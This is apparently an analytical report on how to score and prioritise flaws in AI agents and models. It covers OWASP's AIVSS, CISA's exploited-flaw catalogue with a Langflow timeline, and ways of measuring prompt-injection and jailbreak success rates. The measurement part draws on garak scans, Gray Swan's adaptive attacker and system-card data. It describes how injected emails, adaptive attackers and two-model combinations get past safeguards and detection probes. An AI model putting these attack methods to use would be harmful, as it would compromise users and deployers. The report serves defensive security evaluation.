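| Multi-agent | works alone | coordinates with many other agents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
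| Self-modification | has a fixed configuration | can change its tools or code | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | | | **8.0** | **6.0** |

For the broad agent, the uplift is (10 − 8.7) × 0.80 × 0.97, or about 1.01, which brings the AIVSS score to 9.7. With the restricted agent's factors, the uplift falls to 0.76 and the score to 9.5, which is still critical. The restrictions barely change the score because a CVSS score of 8.7 leaves only 1.3 points for all ten factors.

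The CVSS score should also change, since the leftover credentials now give access to much less. If an attacker could only make minor changes to some records, the score would be 5.3, which OWASP gives for a vector with that consequence and the same means of attack. The uplift is then 4.7 × 0.60 × 0.97, or about 2.74, and the AIVSS score is 8.0. Most of the improvement comes from recalculating CVSS, which a deployer could have done without AIVSS. An agent that needs approval for every action and can do only minor damage still counts as "high".

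The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. If an assessor credits the broad agent with strong safeguards, its score drops from 9.7 to 6.5, below the restricted agent's 8.0. The maximum score is 6.7 with strong safeguards and 8.3 with partial ones, so this judgement alone can keep any flaw out of the top bands. An assessor might also count human approval twice, as low autonomy and as a safeguard.

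The breakdown of a score is probably more useful to a deployer than the total. If most of the score comes from the uplift, OWASP advises limiting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of focusing on a patch. This advice is sensible for flaws in learned behaviour, which may have no complete patch.

### Are the numbers reliable?

OWASP gives reasons for its weights, but it didn't derive them from data on attacks. It calls the 0.67 floor a provisional value that came from "framework design consensus", and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. An earlier proposal, *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, used quite different weights: 0.25 for base metrics, 0.45 for AI-specific ones and 0.30 for impact.

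AIVSS version 0.8 weights all ten factors equally. An agent that acts alone with powerful tools gets 2 points for those two characteristics, and so does a read-only assistant with a long memory and poor logs. If both have the same CVSS score and safeguards, and score zero on the other eight factors, they get the same AIVSS score, although most security teams would worry far more about the agent with the tools.

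The ratings are also ordinal, meaning that they show order but not distance. "Full" autonomy is more than "partial" autonomy, but there is no evidence that it is twice as much, or that a step in autonomy equals a step in memory. OWASP acknowledges that final scores are ordinal and tells users not to average them across flaws, but the scoring formula itself averages ordinal ratings when it divides the sum of ten factors by ten.

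OWASP advises users to look only at the severity band and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. This avoids some false precision, but one debatable rating can still move a score into another band. In OWASP's example of an attacker who gradually changes an assistant's goals, a CVSS score of 2.1 becomes an AIVSS score of 7.1, or "high". OWASP rates self-modification at 1 in this example because the assistant updates its own goals. But the scoring guide reserves 1 for agents that can alter tools, control flow or code, so another assessor could reasonably choose 0.5, which would lower the score to 6.7, or "medium".

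Some characteristics can raise the score twice. In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises its CVSS score through Subsequent System impact and also contributes to the ratings for tools and multi-agent interaction.

In December 2025, OWASP surveyed the project's contributors, who had helped to build the scoring formula, and it describes the results as an "external validation signal". The survey is weak support for the formula. The contributors ranked ten types of risk by severity, which doesn't test whether people who score the same agent get the same number. They ranked the manipulation of an agent's goals close to the top, but the worked example for that risk has the lowest score of the ten. This comparison is loose, since each example covers only one scenario.

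Westcott, of the security company Spektion, objects mainly to the work involved. Assessors need detailed knowledge of the system and expertise in AI security, so he expects only the developers of AI products to be able to do the scoring. But deployers control permissions and safeguards. He also doubts that anyone can keep scores current. OpenAI's programming tool Codex had 555 releases between January and mid-July 2026, and if 3 per cent of them changed the risk, a deployer would have to rescore one flaw at least 15 times.

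The 3 per cent figure is an assumption, and Spektion sells a competing approach based on monitoring how software behaves. Westcott also claims that AIVSS needs a published CVE, but an assessor can write the CVSS vector for any flaw, and OWASP's examples have no CVEs. His point about who has the necessary information is stronger, because a developer can't know which tools each customer has connected.

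### A decision tree instead of a score

OWASP is also working on a method that avoids the arithmetic. It builds on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the priority-setting method that CERT/CC uses in place of CVSS. The draft, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, is unfinished and still has a placeholder for an introduction, but its decision table is complete. An assessor needs to know three things:

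- whether attackers are using the flaw, or a public demonstration exists
- whether the agent is a "copilot" under close human oversight, a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy
- whether the damage would be contained, significant for a major part of the organisation, or critical to its survival or public safety

| Exploitation | Agent | Contained damage | Significant damage | Critical damage |
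|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | Copilot | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None known | Specialist | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| None known | Prime mover | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Public demonstration | Copilot | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Public demonstration | Specialist | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Public demonstration | Prime mover | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
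| Active attacks | Copilot | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Specialist | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |
| Active attacks | Prime mover | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

A "scheduled" fix can wait for regular maintenance, and an "out-of-cycle" fix must be made sooner. OWASP intends the tree and the scores to work together, but this table takes neither CVSS nor AIVSS scores as inputs.

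The agent with leftover credentials and broad permissions would probably count as a "prime mover". If a demonstration were public and the damage significant, the priority of the fix would be "out-of-cycle". The restricted version would more likely be a "specialist" whose damage is contained, so its fix could be "scheduled". The restrictions change what the security team does, whereas the AIVSS score stayed in the top two bands throughout.

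The 27 outcomes are still expert judgements, but a deployer can see each one and change any it disagrees with. The tree also needs less upkeep. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends rating the agent once for the whole system and again after major changes, rather than for every flaw.

That rating combines the agent's power to act, its exposure to a changing environment and how predictable it is. An agent with very limited power to act is still rated a prime mover if its environment is highly changeable and its behaviour is opaque, even though CERT/CC defines a prime mover as an agent with broad autonomy that can interact with critical infrastructure. As a result, an agent's flaws could keep the same priority even after a deployer removes its tools.

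## Evidence that attackers are using a flaw

CERT/CC's decision tree for agents depends partly on whether attackers are already using a flaw, which a deployer can seldom tell from its own logs. Public signals can help. CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have used. EPSS, the forecast mentioned earlier, estimates how likely exploitation activity is in the next 30 days. SSVC, the method behind the tree, combines facts about exploitation, automation and impact into a decision about how an organisation should respond.

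### What counts as exploitation

CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for a KEV listing. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, there must be reliable evidence of active exploitation, and users must have a clear remedy. The remedy is usually an update, but it can also be removing a product that no longer gets updates.

The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue counts failed attempts as active exploitation. Even an attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine set up to attract attackers, can qualify a flaw for listing. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing a proof of concept don't count. A listing is therefore strong evidence that attackers are trying to use a flaw, but weaker evidence that they have harmed anyone. This distinction can get lost when other databases reuse the catalogue. For example, GCVE, a European vulnerability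 database, labels one KEV listing "successful exploitation" with 80 per cent confidence.

CISA gets its evidence from security companies, researchers and partners, and its analysts also search public sources every day. The agency says it updates the catalogue within 24 hours of receiving evidence of exploitation, according to SecurityWeek.

### Langflow, from report to listing

The KEV listing that GCVE labelled this way is for CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in Langflow, an open-source web application for building AI agents from ready-made components. Versions before 1.3.0 let anyone who could reach the server run code on it without logging in. Most Langflow servers on the internet had logins switched on, but the part of the program with the flaw didn't check them.

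The timeline below combines Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025), MITRE's official record, *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), and OpenCVE's change log, *CVE-2025-3248* (2025). The figures for April's attacks come from Ullrich's *SANS Stormcast Monday April 14th* (2025), a podcast from a security training institute that runs honeypots.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
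|---|---|
| February | The security company Horizon3.ai reports the flaw to Langflow |
| Late March | Langflow releases version 1.3.0, which fixes it |
| 7 April | VulnCheck publishes the CVE record, with a CVSS score of 9.8 |
| 8 April | CISA enters its first SSVC values: exploitation "none", automatable "no", technical impact "total" |
| 9 April | A researcher publishes a working exploit, and Horizon3.ai follows with its own |
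| 11 April | SANS reports a single attempt to use the flaw |
| 14 April | SANS has recorded about a thousand attempts |
| 5 May | CISA adds the flaw to KEV and changes its values to "active" and "yes" |
| 26 May | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |
| 16 July | EPSS puts the chance of exploitation activity at 93 per cent |

A deployer that waited for the KEV listing would have acted 24 days after SANS reported the first attempt. The requests SANS recorded were meant to run a command that reads a file of user accounts, which seems to meet CISA's definition of an attempt. CISA may therefore have had grounds to list the flaw by mid-April. Help Net Security could not establish whether CISA relied on the SANS findings or on another, unpublished report.

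The CVE identifier also came late. According to Ullrich, Langflow ignored the report until Horizon3.ai wrote the patch itself. Langflow then applied it but never acknowledged a vulnerability or issued a CVE. Until VulnCheck published a CVE, attackers could study the public fix while deployers had no KEV entry, EPSS estimate or SSVC values to look up.

Attacks continued after the listing. In mid-June, Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that the monitoring company GreyNoise had seen attempted attacks from more than 370 internet addresses in a month. He also reported that more than 1,600 Langflow servers were visible on the internet, up from about 470 in early May, though nobody knew how many were still vulnerable. OpenCVE's page may not have helped, because OpenCVE says in the remediation section that there is no vendor fix, while the official record links to the patch.

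### From four questions to a deadline

SSVC is a general method, and organisations can build different trees with it. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued one to US civilian agencies as Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* explains its structure, which has four questions:

1. Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
2. Is the affected machine publicly exposed?
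3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the machine?

If the flaw is in KEV and gives an attacker total control, the agency has three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. The limit can still be three days for a flaw outside KEV if the machine is exposed, the attack can be automated and the attacker would gain total control, according to VPNCentral's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. For the lowest-risk flaws, the agency can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. The deadlines don't depend on CVSS scores, which agencies no longer have to use to set priorities, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports.

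CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) says the agency publishes answers to the first, third and fourth questions for every CVE. The organisation that runs the machine has to answer only the second.

The directive came a year after the Langflow attacks, but its decision tree can be applied to them. On 8 April 2025, an internet-facing Langflow server would have counted as exposed, and an attacker could gain total control of it. The flaw wasn't in KEV, and CISA had answered "no" on whether the attack could be automated, so the flaw would not have met the second three-day rule. But the attack needed only a web request, with no account or user action, and CISA later changed its answer to "yes". A deployer that had judged automation for itself could have applied the three-day deadline on 8 April, a day before the first public exploit.

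A deployer can also change the answer to the second question. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that measures such as taking a system off the internet can shift the deadline. Exposure is harder to judge for AI. The directive tells agencies to track machines that outsiders can reach over the network, but an email assistant on an internal server might not qualify, even though any stranger can send it text. A company that adopts the tree should probably treat any model that reads outside content as exposed.

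### The AI products in the catalogue

Expel, a company that sells security services, lists eleven AI-related flaws in KEV as of 19 August 2026.

| Product | What it does | Date added to KEV |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Builds AI agents | 5 May 2025; 25 March, 21 May, 7 July, 21 July and 5 August 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Connects applications to many models | 8 May and 8 June 2026 |
| Trivy | Scans software for security problems | 26 March 2026 |
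| Ray | Spreads AI workloads over many machines | 17 August 2026 |
| MLflow | Manages machine-learning projects | 19 August 2026 |

None of these products is a model. Trivy isn't an AI product either, but Expel lists the malicious code in some Trivy releases among the risks to LiteLLM users. Ten of the eleven entries date from 2026, five from the six weeks to 19 August. Attackers may have become more interested in AI tools, or researchers may have started watching them more closely.

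Expel's tables also show that a flaw's EPSS estimate doesn't always match its KEV status. CVE-2026-9198, the most recent Langflow entry, had an EPSS estimate of only 17 per cent although CISA already had evidence of attacks. A 2024 flaw in Gradio, a tool for building web pages around models, had an estimate of 85 per cent but isn't among Expel's KEV entries. A low estimate is no reason to delay fixing a flaw that is already in KEV. EPSS is more useful for ranking the much larger number of flaws that CISA hasn't listed.

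### What Expel's 4.2 per cent measures

Expel tracked more than 1,250 AI-related CVEs from 50 vendors in 2026 and reported evidence of exploitation for 4.2 per cent of them. This figure covers only the CVEs Expel tracked and the exploitation it had evidence for, so it is not the share of all AI flaws that attackers have used.

Expel's evidence includes news of attacks and KEV listings, but also suppliers' advisories, EPSS scores and proofs of concept, so some of the flaws it counts may never have been used in an attack. For example, one of its three entries for Claude lists only a public demonstration as an indicator.

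The 4.2 per cent figure also doesn't match the 1,250 CVEs. Expel found 33 CVEs with evidence of use by attackers, which is 2.6 per cent of 1,250. The figure seems to describe only the ten products Expel examined in detail, since their CVEs add up to 770 in its table and 33 is about 4.3 per cent of that. Even the 770 is approximate, because Expel gives LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, 82 CVEs in one place and 55 in another.

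The 33 also isn't a full count of exploited flaws, because Expel selected only the top three CVEs for each of nine products and the top six for Langflow. If Ollama, a tool for running models locally, had ten exploited flaws, Expel would still have counted only three. As a measure of attacks, the figure could be too high because it includes demonstrations, or too low because it leaves out lower-ranked CVEs.

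Nine of the 33 flaws, including the one in Trivy, are in the KEV catalogue. This stricter count is about 1.2 per cent of the 770. Expel has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need help finding the few flaws that matter, but the KEV figure is consistent with its broad conclusion that recorded attacks involve a small minority of AI-related CVEs.

### Why recorded attacks may be few

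Attackers may have easier options than exploiting most of these flaws. Many of the flaws require an account on the target system or an unusual configuration, and a criminal who can get in with a stolen password doesn't need them.

But the record would also be short if nobody noticed the attacks. Honeypots are good at catching attacks on public servers, and the AI tools in KEV are mostly software that companies run as servers. Few honeypots imitate an employee's coding assistant that opens a poisoned file. In a real company, such an attack might look like an assistant reading a document and sending a message, which are both routine. Without logs of what the model read and why it acted, the security team may have nothing to report to CISA.

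CISA's definition of exploitation makes this worse because it requires evidence that someone executed malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. An email that gets an assistant to forward a confidential file contains no code in the usual sense. An analyst who reads the definition literally might leave such an attack out, although CISA could interpret it more broadly. The requirement for a clear remedy is another obstacle when a supplier can only make a model somewhat harder to fool.

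A missing KEV entry is therefore some evidence that attackers are not using a flaw in a popular server that researchers watch closely, but it is very little evidence when the flaw is in an assistant that handles private email.

### What NVD's change means for AI software

KEV now also affects how much other data a CVE record gets. Since 15 April 2026, NVD has given priority to three groups of CVEs, which SiliconANGLE's *NIST shifts National Vulnerability Database to risk-based triage* (2026) lists:

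- flaws in KEV, which NIST aims to analyse within one business day
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in software that a US executive order classes as critical

NIST analysed nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. It moved its unfinished records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Many small open-source AI tools probably fall outside the second and third groups, so their flaws may get a full analysis only after someone has exploited them.

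Such delays aren't entirely new. According to OpenCVE's log, the product code and a second weakness type were added to Langflow's record on 7 May 2025, a month after publication and two days after the KEV listing. Of two ChromaDB flaws recorded after the change, NVD scored one but not the other, which HiddenLayer rated 10.0. Two records can't establish a pattern, but they show that a high severity score doesn't guarantee an NVD assessment.

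A missing second score does little harm if the CNA has supplied one. Missing product data matters more, because scanning software may fail to match the flaw to the products a company runs. CNAs can supply this data themselves, as VulnCheck did by including a product code in its Langflow record. NVD now reanalyses an altered record only when it knows of a change that materially affects its data, so deployers should check the CNA's version for later corrections.

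Scanner vendors add their own data, but mostly for the best-known flaws. Expel checked whether Tenable, Qualys and Rapid7 had published an identifier for each flaw. Coverage was 94 per cent for the AI flaws in KEV and 60 per cent for the 33 with any evidence of exploitation. For the three from Hugging Face, which hosts models and publishes software for using them, coverage was 22 per cent, or two of nine possible matches. A clean scan could easily mean that the scanner had no check for the flaw.

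### What users say they lack

At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, several users of the data described similar gaps. Ray Carney of Tenable said that a CVE record shows that a vulnerability exists, but not whether an organisation should fix it first. To decide that, users need to know whether attackers are using the flaw, who those attackers are, and whether they could reach the vulnerable part of the organisation's system.

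Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said it is hard to trace a flaw in one component to the products that contain it, because names are inconsistent and identifiers incomplete. A company that buys a chatbot without knowing it contains LiteLLM may have this problem. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys wanted records to show how flaws combine. That would help with AI agents, where a modest injection flaw can become serious when another flaw gives the agent too much access.

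Chris Nims of the bank Capital One questioned how much effort should go into setting priorities. Engineers can spend longer debating whether a flaw is exploitable than it would take to fix it. He described using AI to write fixes that people then reviewed, with about 80 per cent needing no human changes. This approach works for a bank's own code but not for a hosted assistant.

Tenable and Qualys sell tools that supply some of the missing context, so their speakers had reason to stress that it was missing. Only 17 per cent of participants said their main role was managing an organisation's vulnerabilities, and the organisers treated the forum's polls as a trial run. The complaints are still credible because they match gaps in actual records, including the confusion over GitLab's editions.

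### How long a deployer has to act

In the Langflow case, the first public exploit appeared about two weeks after the fix, and SANS reported an attempt to exploit the flaw two days later. The second interval can't shrink much, but AI could shorten the first considerably, since a model can compare the old and new code and help write an attack. Participants in the July forum reported faster exploit development, and CISA's directive warns that attackers' use of AI may further narrow the time between a patch and an attack.

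CISA's deadlines have changed accordingly. In 2025, federal agencies had 21 days to deal with the Langflow flaw after its KEV listing, but under the new directive they would have three days. The new limits apply from 7 December 2026, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Deployers in late 2026 should therefore count the time they have to patch an AI tool on the public internet from the day the fix appears. A KEV listing is a reason to look for intruders as well as to patch, since an update fixes the flaw but rarely removes someone who is already inside. Companies that can't patch within days can gain time by limiting who can reach the tool. Horizon3.ai recommended caution about putting any recently developed AI tool on the internet, and suggested placing it on an isolated network or behind a company-wide login.

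Speed helps less with hosted models and learned behaviour, where the deployer often has no complete fix to install.

### OWASP's ranking for weaknesses without a CVE

KEV requires a CVE identifier, and both EPSS and CISA's SSVC values are attached to CVE records. Because developers rarely assign identifiers to model behaviour, most jailbreaks have none of the three signals. Some prompt injection flaws have a CVE, but the signals then apply to one flaw in one product, so a deployer can't use them to predict how the same model would respond to a differently worded attack.

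OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks for applications built on large language models is a partial substitute. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) also compared practitioners' ranking with records of what had gone wrong. It collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them by type of risk. According to ReversingLabs, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the ranking still relies mainly on practitioners' votes.

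Prompt injection ranked first among LLM risks even though the records contained few cases of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that people or software rely on, rose from ninth place to seventh and was among the most common risks in the data. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said the vote and the records matched most clearly on excessive agency, now third, which is the risk of giving a model more tools or permissions than it needs.

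OWASP calls its records "real-world incidents", but those drawn from vulnerability databases may describe weaknesses that nobody has exploited. Its sources also tend to miss learned behaviour and unreported harm, so prompt injection would look rare in these data even if it were common. The experts may have been right to rank prompt injection first, but these records can't show whether they were.

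The result on excessive agency is more useful to a deployer because it doesn't depend on knowing how often attacks occur. OWASP recommends giving agents fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. A company can do that for its email assistant without waiting for a CVE, but it would still have to test how easily a stranger's message could mislead the assistant.

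## Measuring how often attacks on a model succeed

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack on an email assistant may fail nine times and work on the tenth. For weaknesses in learned behaviour, exploitability is therefore a frequency. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve their goal. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend this kind of test, which accounts for chance.

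To measure an attack success rate, a tester has to choose a set of attacks, a target, a number of attempts and a rule for judging success. The target includes the model, its settings, its standing instructions, its tools and any safeguards around it. Changing any of these choices can change the rate greatly, sometimes by a factor of ten or more.

### A garak report on Kimi-K2

In February 2026, AVID (2026) published a test of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The report, AVID-2026-R0165, is one of hundreds that come from the scanner garak. Garak made 256 attempts to attack the model, hosted by Together AI, using a single probe for prompt injection. Judging by the probe's name, the model's task was to translate from English into French. A detector, a small program that looks for trigger phrases in each answer, classified each attempt as a success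 or failure.

The result fills one row, which lists 55 passed, 256 in total and a score of 21.5. In garak, a "pass" means that the attack failed. According to garak's *report (AVID)*, the scores exported to AVID are average pass percentages, and garak's *Calibration* gives the pass rate as one minus the attack success rate. Against Kimi-K2, then, 55 attacks failed and the other 201 succeeded, which is a success rate of 78.5 per cent. The score is easy to mistake for the attack success rate because AVID's introduction to the table mentions counting failures.

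If the 256 attempts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be roughly 73 to 83 per cent. The scanner calculates such intervals by default for 30 or more attempts, according to garak's *Reporting*, but AVID's table doesn't include them. The interval also doesn't account for the choice of attack, which matters far more here. Three other reports have the same model, host and number of attempts, and share one detector, so only the probe differs.

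| Report | garak probe | Attacks resisted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID-2026-R0200 | HijackLongPrompt | 38 of 256 | 85.2% |
| AVID-2026-R0198 | HijackHateHumans | 98 of 256 | 61.7% |
| AVID-2026-R0199 | HijackKillHumans | 227 of 256 | 11.3% |

Kimi-K2 may be less robust than a deployer who found only the last report would think. Judging by their names, two of the probes try to make the model write something hostile about humans, and it may have refused the most violent wording without recognising the injection. An attacker trying to steal a company's invoices has no reason to use violent wording, so the model might not refuse.

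The scanner can also grade a model against a group of recent models from various developers. A model gets a good relative grade if it resists more attacks than the others, even if most attacks succeed against all of them. The relative grade can therefore help a company choose between two models, but it is little help in deciding whether either is secure enough for a task like reading email from strangers.

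### From one attempt to many

An attacker usually needs only one success. If each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

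Even at a success rate of 1 per cent, an attacker who can send a hundred emails has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

The formula is valid only if attempts are independent, and real attempts often aren't. Suppose a tester tries five prompts five times each and gets five successes, or 20 per cent. If every prompt worked once, an attacker with five tries at any one of them would have succeeded. If one prompt worked all five times and the other four never did, an attacker with five tries at a randomly chosen prompt would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. The formula gives 67 per cent in both cases. To distinguish them, garak reports hit@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a prompt succeeds, averaged over all the prompts.

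An attacker's chance of success can rise much more slowly over repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. VentureBeat reported that a single prompt injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 86 per cent after ten tries, but the measured figure was 78.6 per cent after 200. Some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts achieved little on the hard ones.

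Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal is more likely to succeed on the tenth attempt than on the first, so the formula would understate the risk. But a string of failed attempts gives the defender more chances to notice the attack.

Successes can cluster across users too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 warns that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. A 1 per cent success rate might mean that each email compromises one assistant in a hundred, or that 99 emails compromise none and the hundredth compromises almost every assistant in the company. The average number of leaks is the same, but in the second case they happen all at once.

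### How much a clean test rules out

Even when no attack succeeds in testing, the true success rate, p, could be above zero. The chance of seeing no success in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3/n. After 300 trials with no success, the true rate could still be 1 per cent, which would give an attacker a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Lowering the bound to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 trials with no success.

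Repeating an attack doesn't always add independent trials. If a tester runs ten attacks 30 times each, and each attack either always works or never does, the 300 attempts give only ten independent results. If all of them are failures, the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 26 per cent.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on. The attacker tried to extract information through chat on 100 harmful questions and 100 "dual-use" ones, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. According to Anthropic, the attacker got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. Zero successes on 100 harmful questions is consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent on similar questions, and the result applies only to attackers about as skilled as this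 one.

### Who decides that an attack worked

For some attacks, a program can check the outcome directly. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker can call the target model up to 400 times, and a separate check then determines whether the attack reached a concrete goal in an isolated environment. Prompt injection often allows a similar check, such as whether a file has left the system.

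A jailbreak usually produces text, and testers need a way to judge whether it is harmful. With thousands of answers to check, they mostly use another language model or a program that matches phrases. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) examines what happens when a tester changes the judge but keeps the model's answers the same. The judges disagreed in 22 of 25 attack categories. Adding a verification step raised the scanner's reliability from 72 to 89 per cent.

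These errors distort low rates most. If a judge catches a share r of the real successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, then:

Measured rate = p × r + (1 − p) × f

If a judge catches 90 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of failed ones, a true success rate of 50 per cent is measured as 46 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. But a true rate of 1 per cent is measured as 2.9 per cent, and more than two-thirds of the recorded successes are actually failures. A judge that rarely flags failures but misses many successes can make a vulnerable model appear to resist nearly all attacks.

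Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the scanner's developers compare its detectors with labelled answers and publish the error rates. Some detectors have no published error rates, and for these garak's confidence intervals assume that the detector makes no mistakes. A published precision figure, the share of flagged answers that are real successes, may not apply to a new test, because precision falls when real successes are rarer than among the labelled answers.

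Even when a judge is accurate, people can disagree about what should count as a successful attack. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, sent more than 6,500 requests, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that Fable 5.1 alone had never produced a complete working exploit. In four of the sessions, however, the testers got one by combining Fable 5.1's output with work from a less capable model. The count is therefore zero or four, depending on whether the rule allows help from another model. Anthropic has a fair reason for preferring zero, because the second model supplied the critical steps in all four cases, but real attackers can also use two models.

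### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark for prompt injection. According to Anthropic, Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government bodies that evaluate AI models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. Gray Swan runs the test itself, so the scores are not official findings. The benchmark has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, which cover programming, using tools and operating a computer through its graphical interface. Gray Swan selected the attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked on many models.

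This set of attacks is fixed, so it is easy to rerun and tests every model the same way, but a model may resist known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 programming scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the new model.

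The table compares three models on both tests. All three had "thinking" on, which lets a model reason before it answers. The last two columns show Shade's results without safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
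| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

The models rank differently on the two tests. Fable 5.1 had the best score Anthropic reported on the fixed attacks, with a success rate of 0.1 per cent for a single attempt, but Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. Programming alone doesn't explain this, since only 0.3 per cent of the fixed attacks on programming scenarios succeeded within 15 attempts. The two tests use different scenarios, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap. Still, a company that chose Fable 5.1 over Opus 5 for a programming agent because of the fixed benchmark could have chosen the model that is easier to attack. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than either against Shade, which succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts and in seven scenarios.

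Anthropic calls this test "deliberately permissive", because real attackers seldom know the exact deployment and risk detection with repeated attempts. That reasoning holds for a company's private assistant, but less well for a popular programming tool, since an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on it in private. An attacker could also train against the current model, which Shade did not do.

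### The model alone or the whole product

Anthropic can add classifiers, which it calls probes, that flag text in a tool's output that looks like an injected instruction. With the probes on, Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 fell from 9.26 to 2.05 per cent of attempts. The number of scenarios it broke at least once fell much less, from 31 to 18 out of 40. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, Shade would have broken 39 scenarios within 200 tries at the 2.05 per cent rate. The probes therefore appear to have protected some scenarios very well and others only partly, and a deployer can't tell from the totals which kind its own system resembles.

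Small differences between such figures may not be meaningful. For Sonnet 5 with thinking off, the success rate was 0.20 per cent with the probes and 0.15 per cent without them. Out of 8,000 attempts, that is about 16 successes compared with 12, a difference that is probably due to chance.

A model's instructions affect how often it gives harmful responses, as do its filters. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 plainly harmful requests in seven languages, with no attempt at a jailbreak. Through the programming interface, with no system prompt, 5.33 per cent of responses failed, compared with 0.47 per cent on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt includes safety instructions. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the failing answers discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. Even so, a company that builds a product on the interface can't assume it will get the chat site's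 rate.

When one of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity or biology filters blocks a request, the product can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This happened in 23 per cent of runs on the fixed benchmark and in about half of the programming runs. The older model resisted the attacks about equally well, so the fallback didn't distort the score, but a reader who saw only the column heading "Fable 5.1" would not know that the score came from two models.

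Testers can also get the configuration wrong. Gray Swan found that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the interface's default had changed for newer models. Anthropic corrected the figures in its September system card.

The account that sends the attacks may also affect the measured success rate in ways the tester can't see. OpenAI says it treats accounts more strictly when it assesses them as higher-risk. A tester with a flagged account could therefore measure a lower success rate than a criminal would get with a new account.

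### Comparing developers

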